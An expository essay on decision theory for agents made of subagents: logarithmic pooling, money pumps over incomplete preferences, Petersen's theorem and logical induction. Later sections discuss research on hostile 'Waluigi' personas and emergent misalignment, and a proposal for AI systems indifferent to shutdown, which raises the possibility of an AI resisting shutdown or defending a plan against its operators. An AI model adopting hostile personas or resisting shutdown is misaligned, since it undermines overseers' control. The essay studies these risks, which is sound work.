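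*On The Independence Axiom* argues that dropping the axiom doesn't make an agent exploitable, and that agents who violate it may be the most stable when they reflect on their own choices. It cites updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning anything. This is a reasonable defence for an agent that can bind itself, but Ngo's complaint about the cake deal was that Alice and Bob can't rely on each other to keep it.

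### A market, an auction and a vote

Ngo therefore looks for procedures that give subagents little reason to cheat. His simplest example is "I cut, you choose", in which Alice divides the ten cakes into two piles and Bob picks one. Since Bob will take the larger pile, Alice makes the piles equal. Neither has to report a utility function or trust the other.

Even this isn't fully incentive-compatible. Suppose a single cake is half chocolate and half vanilla. Alice likes both equally, but Bob only likes chocolate. If Alice knows this, she can put 51% of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the first piece, and Alice gets almost three quarters of the cake. Bob still gets just over half of what he values, but Alice does better by exploiting what she knows than by cutting the cake into two pieces that she values equally.

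For a whole agent, Ngo suggests different procedures for beliefs, plans and values.

The coalition's **beliefs** would come from a prediction market, as in logical induction. In a market, a subagent can specialise in questions it understands and profit from any inconsistency it notices. A common alternative is to average the subagents' predictions, weighted by confidence, but subagents could then gain by misstating their predictions or confidence.

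**Plans** would come from an auction like the one in a BRIA. A subagent can profit from predicting any part of a complex plan, but to make the plan happen it needs control of every part, so the auction sells the right to carry out a whole plan. Ngo argues that a rational subagent will never bid more than it expects to receive. A commenter replied that a subagent might overbid to mislead its rivals and profit later. Subagents without close rivals might also bid too little, as Chang and colleagues' bidders did. The BRIA theorems give guarantees about the whole agent's rewards, but they don't show that honest bidding is each subagent's best strategy.

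The subagents would set the agent's values by voting, because no later event can settle a bet on what is good. Ngo prefers random-ballot voting, which Newberry and Ord proposed for an imaginary parliament of moral views. The agent draws one vote at random and does what that voter chose. If the voters can't make deals, each does best by voting for its favourite option, because its vote matters only when the agent draws it.

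But subagents often could do better by making deals. Take policies A, B and C from the discussion of merging, which give the two subagents 10 and 2, 8 each, and 2 and 10. If the subagents have one vote each, their expected utilities are:

| | The other votes for C | The other votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| **One votes for A** | 6 and 6 | 9 and 5 |
| **One votes for B** | 5 and 9 | 8 and 8 |

Both subagents gain if they agree to vote for B. Ngo counts this as an advantage, because repeated compromises would build larger coalitions out of smaller ones. But whatever the other does, each subagent gets 1 more by voting for its own favourite, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The subagents need some way of enforcing the compromise, which they lacked when they divided the cakes. Ngo also acknowledges that a subagent could start with an extreme position to win concessions.

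The market and the auction rest on the theorems about logical inductors and BRIAs, while the honesty of random-ballot voting when voters make no deals follows from the rule itself. Ngo conjectures that utility maximisers bargaining over procedures would often arrive at something like a combination of all three. He cites Critch's theorem as support because its parties effectively bet their influence on their disagreements. However, Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and can't back out, and Ngo argues for procedures because real subagents often can't count on either.

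Combining the procedures could also create new reasons to cheat. A BRIA takes its rewards as given, but in Ngo's agent the rewards would depend on the vote. A subagent that is good at one kind of plan could therefore profit by voting for whatever goals that plan serves. Ngo gives no proof that the combined system avoids this, and describes the work as vague and tentative.

He also asks whether some honest procedures lead naturally to the deals that bargaining theory recommends. Peitler gives one such procedure. Each agent proposes an outcome and rates, from 0 to 1, how good it is for every agent. If the proposals disagree, the one with the highest total rating goes to each agent in turn. An agent can accept the outcome or take a payoff equal to its rating in that proposal, in which case everyone else gets what they would have without a deal. An agent whose rating is exaggerated therefore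 has a reason to reject the outcome. In equilibrium, everyone proposes the same outcome, one that maximises the rescaled sum. But the agents have to know each other's utilities already, so the procedure helps an arbitrator who lacks that information more than it helps subagents who don't trust each other.

### Pooling probability distributions

Ngo's other starting point is active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent predicts the outcomes it favours and then acts to make those predictions come true. In this theory, a goal is a prediction that the agent would rather fulfil than revise. Ngo thinks the theory does not explain how goals compete within one agent.

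Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, give a mathematical model of how such goals might combine. They represent each agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, $P_i$, and treat the logarithm of an outcome's probability as the agent's utility for it. If a group adds up its members' utilities with weights $\beta_i$ and turns the result back into probabilities, it gets the logarithmic pool,

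$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the weighted geometric mean that Dietrich used to combine beliefs. Many neural networks add up scores in their last layer before converting them to probabilities, so combining the scores from several components amounts to logarithmic pooling. The pool also gives each member a veto, since any outcome to which one member gives a probability of 0 has a probability of 0 in the pool.

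The alternative is the linear pool, which averages the probabilities themselves. Lee and colleagues call it a random dictatorship because it is the same as picking a member at random and letting it act alone. Random-ballot voting without deals works much the same way.

To judge whether a member benefits from joining, they define its welfare gap,

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_P[\log P_i] - \mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\log P_i].$$

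This is the member's expected log score when the pool determines what happens, minus its expected log score when it acts alone.

Suppose that one subagent orders a pepperoni pizza 8% of the time, orders a mushroom pizza 2% of the time, and otherwise cooks. Another has the two pizza probabilities reversed. With equal weights, the pepperoni subagent's scores are:

| Who decides | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cooking | Pepperoni subagent's expected score |
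|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni subagent | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | −0.3751 |
| Mushroom subagent | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | −0.4583 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.918 | −0.3595 |
| Linear pool | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | −0.4167 |

Because the two subagents are symmetric, the logarithmic pool raises each subagent's score by about 0.016, and the linear pool lowers it by about 0.042. Each subagent gives the other's pizza a low probability, which sharply lowers that pizza's probability in the logarithmic pool, and the probability of cooking rises to make up the difference.

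Lee and colleagues prove that two different agents can't both benefit in this way if there are only two outcomes. If agent $i$ gives the first outcome a probability of $x_i$ and the pool gives it $x$, then

$$\Delta_i = (x - x_i)\log\frac{x_i}{1-x_i}.$$

An agent therefore gains only if pooling raises the probability of the outcome the agent already considers more likely. But the pool's probability always lies between the two agents' probabilities. If one agent goes bowling 60% of the time and the other 90%, the pool goes bowling about 79% of the time, so the first gains and the second loses. If one usually goes bowling and the other usually has a picnic, both lose.

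They also prove that a linear pool can't make anyone better off without making someone else worse off, however many outcomes there are. For two agents, the reason is short. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$, measures how far one distribution is from another. It is 0 if they are identical and positive otherwise. Multiplying each agent's gain by its weight and adding the results gives

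$$-\beta_1\beta_2\,\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(P_1\|P_2) + \mathrm{KL}(P_2\|P_1)\bigr],$$

which is negative unless the agents are identical. One agent can gain, but the other's weighted loss is always larger.

With three or more outcomes, there are groups of every size whose members can all benefit from a logarithmic pool. As in the pizza example, the members of these groups agree on a very likely outcome and differ about rare ones. If each member is nearly certain of a different outcome, no reasonable set of weights benefits them all. Members who are nearly identical can't all benefit either.

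The results also limit what we can learn by dividing an agent into parts. Lee and colleagues show that any distribution is the logarithmic pool of any number of different subagents, so we learn nothing about an agent from the fact that it can be decomposed. Requiring every subagent to benefit is a stronger test. But even when an agent gains by joining a group, a subagent inside it may lose.

### What the gain measures

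The pepperoni subagent seems to have little reason to want its gain of 0.016. Its chance of getting a pepperoni pizza has halved, and its score rises only because it cooks more often. If log-probability were its utility, it would never have ordered a pizza, because it could have gained 0.27 by always cooking, which doesn't require a partner.

Lee and colleagues' own formula shows where the gain comes from:

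$$\Delta_i = H(P_i) - H(P) - \mathrm{KL}(P\|P_i).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. An agent can gain only if the pooled distribution is less spread out than its own. In the pizza example, the fall in entropy adds 0.036 to the agent's gain and the divergence subtracts 0.020. If the agent also values variety, and entropy is added to its utility, then its original distribution becomes its best choice, which would explain why it sometimes orders pizza. But the entropy terms then cancel, leaving only the divergence, so the agent could never gain by joining any group.

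The researchers justify log scores by pointing out that training rewards neural networks for giving high probabilities to the text in their training data. But that text comes from outside the network, so the network can't raise its score by making the text more predictable. In the welfare gap, the pool produces the outcomes its members are scored on. If the pepperoni subagent were only forecasting what would happen, and trusted its own probabilities, it would expect to lose about 0.021 by adopting the pool's forecast.

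Lee and colleagues also consider agents whose wishes are separate from their probabilities. Two such agents can both gain from pooling even when there are only two outcomes. Suppose one agent goes bowling 90% of the time but would rather have a picnic, and the other has a picnic 90% of the time but would rather go bowling. The pool does each half the time, so each agent gets what it wants 50% of the time instead of 10%. The impossibility result for two outcomes therefore depends on treating what an agent is likely to do as what it wants.

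### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues apply the model to the "Waluigi effect", the claim that training a language model to be helpful can make hostile behaviour easier to elicit. They treat the language model as a logarithmic pool of personas, with a benevolent one called Luigi and an opposed one called Waluigi, named after a video game character and his villainous counterpart.

In their theorem, giving Luigi more weight pushes the model's behaviour in Luigi's direction, so if the behaviour as a whole can change only slightly, other changes in weight must cancel most of that push. Suppose Waluigi's influence is exactly opposite to Luigi's, and a neutral persona has no influence either way. If Luigi's weight rises by 0.1 and the model's behaviour stays the same, Waluigi's weight must also rise by 0.1, and the neutral persona's must fall by 0.2.

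But Waluigi doesn't have to gain weight if another helpful persona can lose it. If the model contains two nearly identical helpful personas, moving weight from one to the other changes almost nothing, and the theorem's general inequality allows this. To conclude that Waluigi must gain weight, the researchers assume that it is the only persona opposed to Luigi and that none of the others loses weight. The second assumption contradicts the conclusion because the weights add up to 1, so if Luigi and Waluigi both gain, some other persona must lose. The argument works if the lost weight comes only from personas that are exactly neutral towards Luigi, as in the example above.

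Under the theorem, the model's overall behaviour also stays almost unchanged, so giving the Waluigi persona more weight does no immediate harm. It would matter if a prompt could later bring that persona out, but the theorem doesn't cover how this would happen.

A further theorem supports deliberately bringing Waluigi out and then suppressing it, because this gives the trainers an additional direction in which to change the model. If that direction is really new and is correlated with the harmful behaviour, using it can reduce harm more for the same small change to the model. However, the comparison doesn't include the drawbacks or risks of bringing Waluigi out.

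Lee and colleagues offer proofs but no experiments, and they say their "personas" need not match anything identifiable inside a trained model. Some experiments suggest that hostile personas can appear. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that when researchers rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for giving incorrect advice, its written reasoning mentioned alternative personas, such as "AntiGPT", much more often than the reasoning of versions rewarded for correct advice. This shows that rewarding bad behaviour can bring out a bad persona, whereas the Waluigi claim is that strengthening a good persona does so.

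*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful training makes a model worse at telling personas apart, rather than giving more weight to a distinct Waluigi. After such training, models answering questionnaires in character chose extreme ratings more often and were less consistent when they repeated a question in the same role. In one model, Qwen3-235B, the internal representations of different personas also varied along fewer dimensions. A direct test of the theorem would strengthen a helpful persona while keeping the model's ordinary behaviour nearly fixed, and then measure whether hostile answers had become easier to elicit.

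## Must an agent fill the gaps in its preferences?

An agent that treats unranked options as interchangeable can lose money by trading. Suppose someone can't rank a music job against an accounting job, and still can't when the accounting job pays a thousand dollars a year less. They might swap the better-paid accounting job for the music job, then swap the music job for the lower-paid accounting job, and end up a thousand dollars a year poorer.

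In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley traces this money pump to Ruth Chang in 1997. Gustafsson uses it in *Money-Pump Arguments* to defend completeness. Someone who found music exactly as good as the lower-paid accounting job would prefer the better-paid job to music, so they would refuse the first swap.

The person can also lose by refusing a swap. They start with the lower-paid accounting job and can swap it for music, then swap music for the better-paid accounting job. If they turn down the first swap, they keep the lower salary when they could have had the higher one. This is called the single-sweetening money pump because it adds a slightly better version of the starting option. The version that ends in a pay cut is called the single-souring money pump.

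The person's preferences don't force them to lose in either case. They could take the music job and keep it. Gustafsson therefore appeals to a principle of caution, under which an agent should avoid a situation where it might choose something worse than what it has and can't choose anything better. This principle requires the accountant to refuse to swap the better-paid job for music. Critics find the principle hard to accept, because the accountant would still be in full control after the swap and could turn down the pay cut.

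The vetoes that protect Wentworth's committee from the souring version guarantee that it loses in the sweetening version.

### A contract over pizza

Wentworth had argued in 2019 that such a committee needn't follow a dominated strategy. In *Why Not Subagents?*, written with David Lorell, he withdraws the claim and says that Soares convinced him it was wrong. Wentworth and Lorell now argue that a committee with gaps in its preferences has a reason to sign a contract that fills them. In their example, the two of them have to share a pizza, and their utilities are:

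| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni pizza to mushroom, but anchovy is David's favorite of the three and John's least favorite. When someone offers to swap their pizza for another, they accept only if both prefer the new one. John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

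John and David could agree before any offers come that John will stop vetoing the move to anchovy and David will stop vetoing the move to pepperoni. But this might be a bad deal for one of them. Suppose they start with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, and get at most one offer. They have a 30% chance of being offered anchovy if they start with mushroom, and a 60% chance of being offered pepperoni if they start with anchovy. David would then give way twice as often as John.

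The solution is to randomise. When they sign the contract, John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his only if a coin lands heads. The results are:

| | No contract | Both give up their vetoes | Randomised contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 50% | 35% | 35% |
| Anchovy | 50% | 35% | 50% |
| Pepperoni | 0% | 30% | 15% |
| David's expected utility | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.15 |
| John's expected utility | 1.50 | 1.95 | 1.65 |

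If both give up their vetoes, John gets all the benefit, and David would lose if pepperoni offers were any more common. Under the randomised contract, the chance of ending up with anchovy stays at 50%. The only change is that 15 percentage points move from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer.

### From one contract to a utility function

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences "strongly incomplete" if the system prefers one option to another but can't rank some third option against either. Here the third option is anchovy. The contract adds two preferences, each with some probability: one for anchovy over mushroom, which makes anchovy more common, and one for pepperoni over anchovy, which makes anchovy less common.

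To find the right probabilities, we start by adding both preferences for certain. If this makes anchovy rarer than it was originally, as in the table, we lower the probability of adding the preference for pepperoni. At a probability of zero, anchovy would be more common than it was originally, so some probability between zero and one leaves it unchanged. If adding both preferences makes anchovy more common, we lower the other probability instead. Either way, the net effect is to replace some mushroom with pepperoni.

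Next, they show that a system without strong incompleteness already has a utility function. They put options that the system can't rank against each other in the same group. If one member of a group beats an option outside it, every other member must beat that option too. If another member were unranked against that option, the preferences would be strongly incomplete, and if another member lost to it, the system would prefer one member of the group to another. The groups therefore form a single ranking, and each option's utility is its group's position in that ranking.

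In the pizza example, David keeps his veto half the time, which leaves anchovy and pepperoni unranked. With so few options, a utility function can give them the same number. Adding a slightly better pepperoni pizza would make the preferences strongly incomplete again, and the two committee members could gain by signing another contract. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a committee will keep signing contracts until it has a utility function, unless the bargaining breaks down.

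They offer this as an intuitive argument and say it needs more rigour. One difficulty is that a pizza can be useful because it can be swapped for another later. If vegetarians are offering sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, John and David should want mushroom even though neither likes it much. The argument then has to include possible future swaps in each pizza's value, and that value changes as time runs out or as they learn more about the vegetarians. A contract that fixed one ranking in advance would become outdated, so they would need to agree on a policy instead.

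### Beliefs and lawyers

John and David also need similar beliefs about which offers are coming. Suppose David expects anchovy offers 10% of the time when they have mushroom, and pepperoni offers 60% of the time when they have anchovy. John expects the reverse. Each thinks his own concession will matter far more often than the other's. With the utilities in the table, David will sign only if his chance of giving up his veto is less than a third of John's, and John will sign only if David's chance is more than three times his own, so no contract of this kind can satisfy both.

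Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might make the deal work. Perhaps they could, but bets shift influence towards whichever subagent predicts better, as in Critch's merged machine. The two subagents might then eliminate their wasteful vetoes but still have changing weights instead of one fixed ranking of pizzas.

Contracts also cost something to arrange. In the worked example, each man gains 0.15, so a lawyer's fee that cost either of them more than that would end the deal. Wentworth and Lorell see a business opportunity when a committee can gain by completing its preferences, because a third party could arrange the contract for a share of the gains. They ask "why aren't you rich yet?" of economists who say that most real markets have no representative agent.

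A market may leave gaps in its preferences because the gains from filling them are not worth the effort of writing, explaining and enforcing the contracts. Wentworth and Lorell expect most of the work to be designing contracts whose benefits are obvious to laypeople, and marketing them. The traders' private information is another obstacle, because it can make waste unavoidable when subagents merge. A market might therefore keep its gaps for a long time without missing any gain that it could easily collect.

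### Planning ahead

Thornley replies that an agent can avoid the money pumps without filling any gaps. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he proposes that an agent that has turned down an option should not later choose anything it likes less. The accountant who gave up the better-paid job for music will then refuse the lower-paid accounting job. They can do this without preferring music, because their earlier choice only settles a decision that their preferences leave open.

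Thornley shows that the rule never makes agents act against their preferences if they know what offers are coming, can reason backwards from the last one, and have transitive strict preferences. Suppose you turned down X and now have to choose between Y and Z. The rule could force you to act against your preferences only if it ruled out Y, because Y is worse than X, and left you with Z, which is worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so you would have foreseen that both options were worse and taken X.

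This rule prevents the souring loss. For the sweetening version, Thornley later proposed a broader rule that he calls Caprice. Under Caprice, the agent compares whole sequences of trades and rules out a sequence if another is at least as good according to all of the agent's utility functions and better according to at least one. It then chooses arbitrarily among the rest.

Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza and know that they can swap it for anchovy, and then anchovy for pepperoni. Caprice rules out keeping the mushroom pizza, because both of them prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They can end up with either anchovy or pepperoni, and they still don't rank one above the other. The rule produces the improvement that the contract was supposed to provide.

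Wentworth objected that real agents don't know in advance which trades will be available. Thornley replied that they can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose there is a 60% chance that someone will offer pepperoni after John and David take anchovy. Taking anchovy, and then pepperoni if it comes, gives David an expected utility of 2.4 and John 2.2. Both would get less from mushroom, so Caprice rules out keeping it. If the chance is only 40%, David's expected utility is 2.6, but John's is 1.8, below the 2 he gets from mushroom. The pair then has no preference between the plan and keeping mushroom, so Caprice allows either.

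A commenter thought that keeping the mushroom pizza in the 40% case was still a mistake. The plan leads either to pepperoni, which beats mushroom, or to anchovy, which the pair can't rank against mushroom. It sometimes does better and never does worse. Thornley's answer is that a general rule of this kind would create a cycle:

- Music beats a coin toss between slightly worse-paid music and slightly better-paid accounting.
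- That coin toss beats accounting.
- Accounting beats a coin toss between slightly worse-paid accounting and slightly better-paid music.
- That coin toss beats music.

An agent that followed the commenter's rule would therefore have the kind of preferences that let the dean drain the candidate's bank account.

An agent that doesn't look ahead at all may miss out on the pepperoni, but it won't know it did, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Thornley concludes that neither farsighted nor short-sighted agents feel the pressure that the coherence arguments describe.

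Wentworth and Lorell anticipated part of this. Their pizza eaters are short-sighted when they trade but farsighted when they sign the contract. That is odd in a person, but it might describe a short-sighted agent whose preferences come from a designer or evolution. Thornley accepts that such a designer might fill the gaps, but only if it expects some opportunities to be more common than others. Suppose taking the music job leads to an offer of better-paid accounting half the time, and taking the accounting job leads to an offer of better-paid music half the time. A short-sighted agent will miss a raise half the time whether the designer makes it prefer music or accounting.

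### What gaps cost when there are gambles

Bales and colleagues say that people who can't rank two goods get no guidance from standard decision theory, and argue for revising it. Any revision needs a rule for how such people should treat gambles, and incomplete preferences have a disadvantage here that complete preferences don't.

Wentworth's original committee has a pepperoni subagent and a mushroom subagent. Suppose each scores a full pizza of its own topping at 1, a full pizza of the other topping at 0, and a pizza lightly topped with both at 0.4. A coin toss between the two full pizzas has an expected score of 0.5 for each subagent, so the committee prefers the toss to the lightly topped pizza. But it doesn't prefer either full pizza to the lightly topped one, because one subagent's score would drop from 0.4 to 0.

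*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes an axiom, Negative Dominance, that forbids this. Under the axiom, if you prefer one gamble to another, you must prefer at least one possible result of the first to at least one possible result of the second. The paper proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with the Independence axiom when an agent has gaps in its preferences over a rich enough range of outcomes. An expected utility maximiser with complete preferences satisfies both axioms.

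The paper recommends keeping the gaps and giving up Independence. Someone could instead keep Independence and accept the committee's preference for the toss, which seems reasonable enough if the subagents see the toss as a fair compromise. Neither choice by itself makes the agent exploitable, but either way the agent's defender has to give up something plausible.

### Petersen's theorem

Thornley's proof covers simple cases with perfect foresight. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) goes well beyond these. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain.

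The agent follows a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. It first finds the plans that are acceptable now, which roughly means that it prefers no other available plan to them. If several remain, it drops any that it would have ruled out earlier. For example, the accountant who has moved to music finds both music and lower-paid accounting acceptable. But lower-paid accounting was worse than an option available at the start, so the accountant stays in music.

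Petersen proves that this rule makes agents invulnerable in any finite decision tree whose structure they know, including trees with chance events. For agents that reconsider their plans at every step, the proof requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The proof for agents that reason backwards from their last choice doesn't require this, so they remain invulnerable even if a predictor decides what to offer them by forecasting how they will respond. The agent's preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as no cycle contains a strict preference.

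The theorem contradicts Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion that avoiding dominated strategies implies having a utility function. According to Petersen, they reached that conclusion by assuming that the agent looks only one trade ahead and keeps what it has unless it strictly prefers the alternative. Their contract remedies that particular way of choosing.

Petersen's agents reach the best available outcomes by making and following plans. Gustafsson (2022) argues in one chapter against "resolute choice", which means sticking to a plan even when you would otherwise choose differently. Gustafsson holds that only the options still open should matter, as in the dean's office. This is a serious objection for anyone with cyclic preferences, who would have to choose something they like less to stick to the plan, but an agent with gaps only has to use the plan to choose between options it can't rank.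 Anyone designing an agent may care more about whether it can stick to a plan than about whether philosophers would call it rational.

### Do the refusals add up?

Wentworth also worried that an agent with gaps in its preferences may gradually come to behave like one without them, if every choice adds another apparent preference. Petersen calls this trammelling. For example, once the accountant has given up the better-paid job, they will always choose music over the lower-paid job, so to an observer they now seem to prefer music.

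Petersen thinks that, when the agent knows what choices lie ahead, this confuses the options it chooses with those it had to choose. A mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up. But it could equally well have walked the other way, and it might do so next time.

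New options that the agent hadn't considered complicate this. Suppose the accountant chose music over better-paid accounting without knowing that anyone would later offer lower-paid accounting. They now have to refuse it, even though they can't rank it against music. Petersen shows that this effect is limited if the options fall into separate classes and the agent can compare any two options within a class but none across classes. Suppose the options are pepperoni and mushroom pizzas in three sizes. An agent that turns down a medium pepperoni pizza has to refuse a small pepperoni one later, but no history of refusals will make it choose between a large pepperoni pizza and a large mushroom one. At least one option from each class always stays open.

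This result doesn't cover chance events or apply to John and David. They can compare pepperoni with sausage, and sausage with anchovy, but not pepperoni with anchovy, so their pizzas don't fall into separate classes. Most committees that agree on a best option have the same problem. How far refusals could complete their preferences is still unknown.

Wentworth wasn't persuaded by the argument about the mule either. In his view, Petersen's rule moves all the trammelling to the start, when the agent picks a plan, and from then on the agent acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replied that the agent's preferences weren't complete even then, because it could have picked any of several plans and might pick a different one if given the same choice again.

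An agent's choices can show that it has no fixed utility function. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then refuses to swap A for a slightly better version of B. If the agent had a fixed utility function over these options, the first two swaps would mean it valued A and B equally, so it would have to accept the third. Caprice allows all three decisions.

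### Machines that don't mind when they stop

The dispute matters to AI safety because Thornley wants to build AI systems that deliberately have gaps in their preferences. A system with complete preferences will rarely be exactly indifferent about when people shut it down, and even a slight preference could lead it to resist shutdown or seek it. In the 2025 version of his proposal, Thornley would train a system to have preferences between lives of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths. Such a system might prefer to put more money in its user's bank account, for example, but be unwilling to give up anything to change its chance of being shut down at any point. Its designers would reduce its reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length and hide its earlier choices of length from it, so that it learns to vary the length at random. Thornley and his coauthors report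 that this works well on simple reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, a more capable system might fill in its missing preferences and start to care when it is shut down.

Petersen's limit on trammelling applies better to this proposal than to the pizza eaters, because lives of different lengths can form the separate classes that the theorem needs. But Wentworth pointed out that choosing randomly between plans isn't enough, because a system that happened to choose a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button might then defend that plan against its operators. Petersen agreed that the choice rule can't prevent this by itself and relied on the other conditions in Thornley's proposal to prevent it, but hadn't yet worked out how an agent that met all the conditions together would behave.

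A capable system may not need gaps in its preferences to be safe. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) points out that a utility function can cover an agent's actions and history as well as the resources it ends up with. A trading program could have complete preferences and still refuse certain ways of making a profit. Keeping gaps open would then be less urgent, but designers would have to specify which actions the system should avoid.

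### What would settle it

Someone who thinks that capable agents must fill the gaps in their preferences needs an example of an agent that follows Petersen's rule and still strictly prefers, in advance, to commit itself to a fuller set of preferences. Showing that the subagents in a model of the agent would like to trade with one another isn't enough. The theorem rules out this preference for commitment when the agent knows the decision tree, so the most promising candidates are agents that face both chance events and options they hadn't imagined. Petersen left that case for later work.

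Wentworth named a different test as his main crux, namely whether a capable agent in a rich environment would still have gaps that show up in its behaviour. An experimenter could offer an agent two options it seems unable to rank, first with one slightly improved and then with the other improved instead, and repeat this after the agent has made thousands of other choices. If its choices were then predictable after every small improvement, the gap would have closed.

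Even if Petersen is completely right, it doesn't follow that gaps last. Thornley concedes that an agent has little reason to protect them. An agent will usually resist having a preference reversed, because it would then make choices that it now dislikes, but gaining a preference between two options it can't rank needn't lead to any such choice. Another critic argues that for any capable agent with gaps, someone could build an equally capable one without them, and that the complete agent would often be simpler. Training might therefore close the gaps even if no money pump does. To find out, researchers could train agents to have gaps, continue training them only to perform well on other tasks, and then repeat the experimenter's offers.

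## What a betting market offers a reasoner with limited computing time

Petersen's agents avoid money pumps by working through a whole decision tree before they act. An agent without time for that has to guess the result, and logical induction is a theory of how to make such guesses. It requires that no efficient program can make unlimited profits at limited risk by betting against the reasoner's probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues derive a long list of good properties from this one condition, but nearly all describe how the reasoner behaves eventually.

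### What the theorems promise

Several of the theorems concern an "easy list", which is an endless list of sentences $\phi_1, \phi_2, \phi_3, \ldots$ where a program can write down the $n$th sentence in time polynomial in $n$. Finding out whether that sentence is true may take far longer. $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)$ is the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$. For the rows on pseudorandom patterns and calibration, every sentence on the list must be provable or refutable.

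| Property | What holds for every logical inductor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | The price of each sentence approaches a limit. | A price can't swing between 40 and 60 cents forever, because a trader would keep buying at 40 and selling at 60. |
| Coherence | The limiting prices obey the probability axioms. | If A provably implies B, A's limiting price is no higher than B's, even if neither is provable or refutable. |
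| Provable patterns | If every sentence on an easy list is a theorem, $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)$ approaches 1. | A slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. For large $n$, the sentence that it does so on input $n$ costs nearly a dollar by day $n$, long before the run finishes. |
| Pseudorandom patterns | If a fraction $p$ of an easy list is true, and no efficient rule can pick out a part with a different fraction, $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)$ approaches $p$. | "This remote digit of pi is a 7" costs about 10 cents. |
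| Calibration | Among sentences on an easy list priced between $a$ and $b$, the fraction that are true, if it settles, settles between $a$ and $b$. | About 80% of the sentences that cost 80 cents are true. |
| Non-dogmatism | A sentence's limiting price is below 1 unless it is provable, and above 0 unless it is refutable. | "Arithmetic is consistent" never becomes certain. |
| Beliefs about its own beliefs | On an easy list, the price of a claim about today's price of $\phi_n$ approaches 1 if the claim is clearly true and 0 if it is clearly false. | If a sentence costs 75 cents, "this sentence costs over 70 cents today" costs nearly a dollar. |
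| Trust in future beliefs | On an easy list, today's price approaches the price that the reasoner expects on a given later day. | A reasoner that expects a price of 90 cents next year already charges about 90 cents. |

Garrabrant and colleagues compare learning provable patterns to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims. After enough of them turned out to be right, Hardy could trust new ones that he could not prove.

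A reasoner can fake calibration by pricing some obvious theorems at 80 cents to make up for too many false sentences among the others at that price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove the stronger result that no efficient rule, even one that uses the prices, can pick out sentences that are underpriced or overpriced on average, as long as the fraction of true sentences among those it picks converges.

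The fraction of true sentences may not settle down. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and each block is entirely true if a particular remote digit of pi is even and entirely false if it is odd. A reasoner that can't predict these digits should price every sentence at 50 cents. But after a block of a billion true sentences, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and if the next block of ten billion is false, the fraction falls to 10% or less. The theorem guarantees only that the average price and the fraction of true sentences will repeatedly come close to each other, without end.

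Beliefs about one's own beliefs can lead to paradox. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 80 cents. Over a series of such sentences, the price approaches 80 cents and ends up so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it will land on. In general, if the reasoner learns that it will later give a sentence a probability above 95%, it should now give it about 95% or more. Sentences about their own prices are an exception. If the reasoner learns that the sentence "my price next week will be below 50 cents" will cost 50 cents or more next week, it should conclude that the sentence is false.

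### How long "eventually" can be

None of these theorems specifies how large $n$ has to be. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we set all its prices on day 23 to zero, because a trader can make only a finite profit in one day. The same is true if we replace the prices for the first trillion days. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about the price of any single sentence on any given day.

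Their algorithm is one particular logical inductor, so we can try to work out a bound for it. Suppose the tenth trader on its list buys a share in the day's theorem whenever it costs 90 cents or less (and a fraction of a share just above that), then waits for the proof before buying again. The trader makes at least 10 cents on each full share. The algorithm's weights limit its total profit to about 3,000 dollars, so it can buy at most about 30,000 full shares.

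But if the $n$th theorem takes until day $2^n$ to prove, a trader that buys on day 10 must wait until day 1,024 for the proof. If it buys again that day, it must wait until day $2^{1024}$, a number with 309 digits. The limit allows for about 30,000 such waits, each far longer than the last, and the market can misprice every theorem in between. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a cleverer trader would profit from the errors sooner, so the real wait should be shorter, but they still describe their convergence bounds as poor.

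Each day's computation is also enormous. To enforce the traders' budgets, the algorithm checks every plausible way of labelling the traded sentences true or false. A hundred unrelated sentences have about $10^{30}$ labellings. It then searches for prices by brute force, and even ten sentences priced to the nearest cent have about $10^{20}$ price combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

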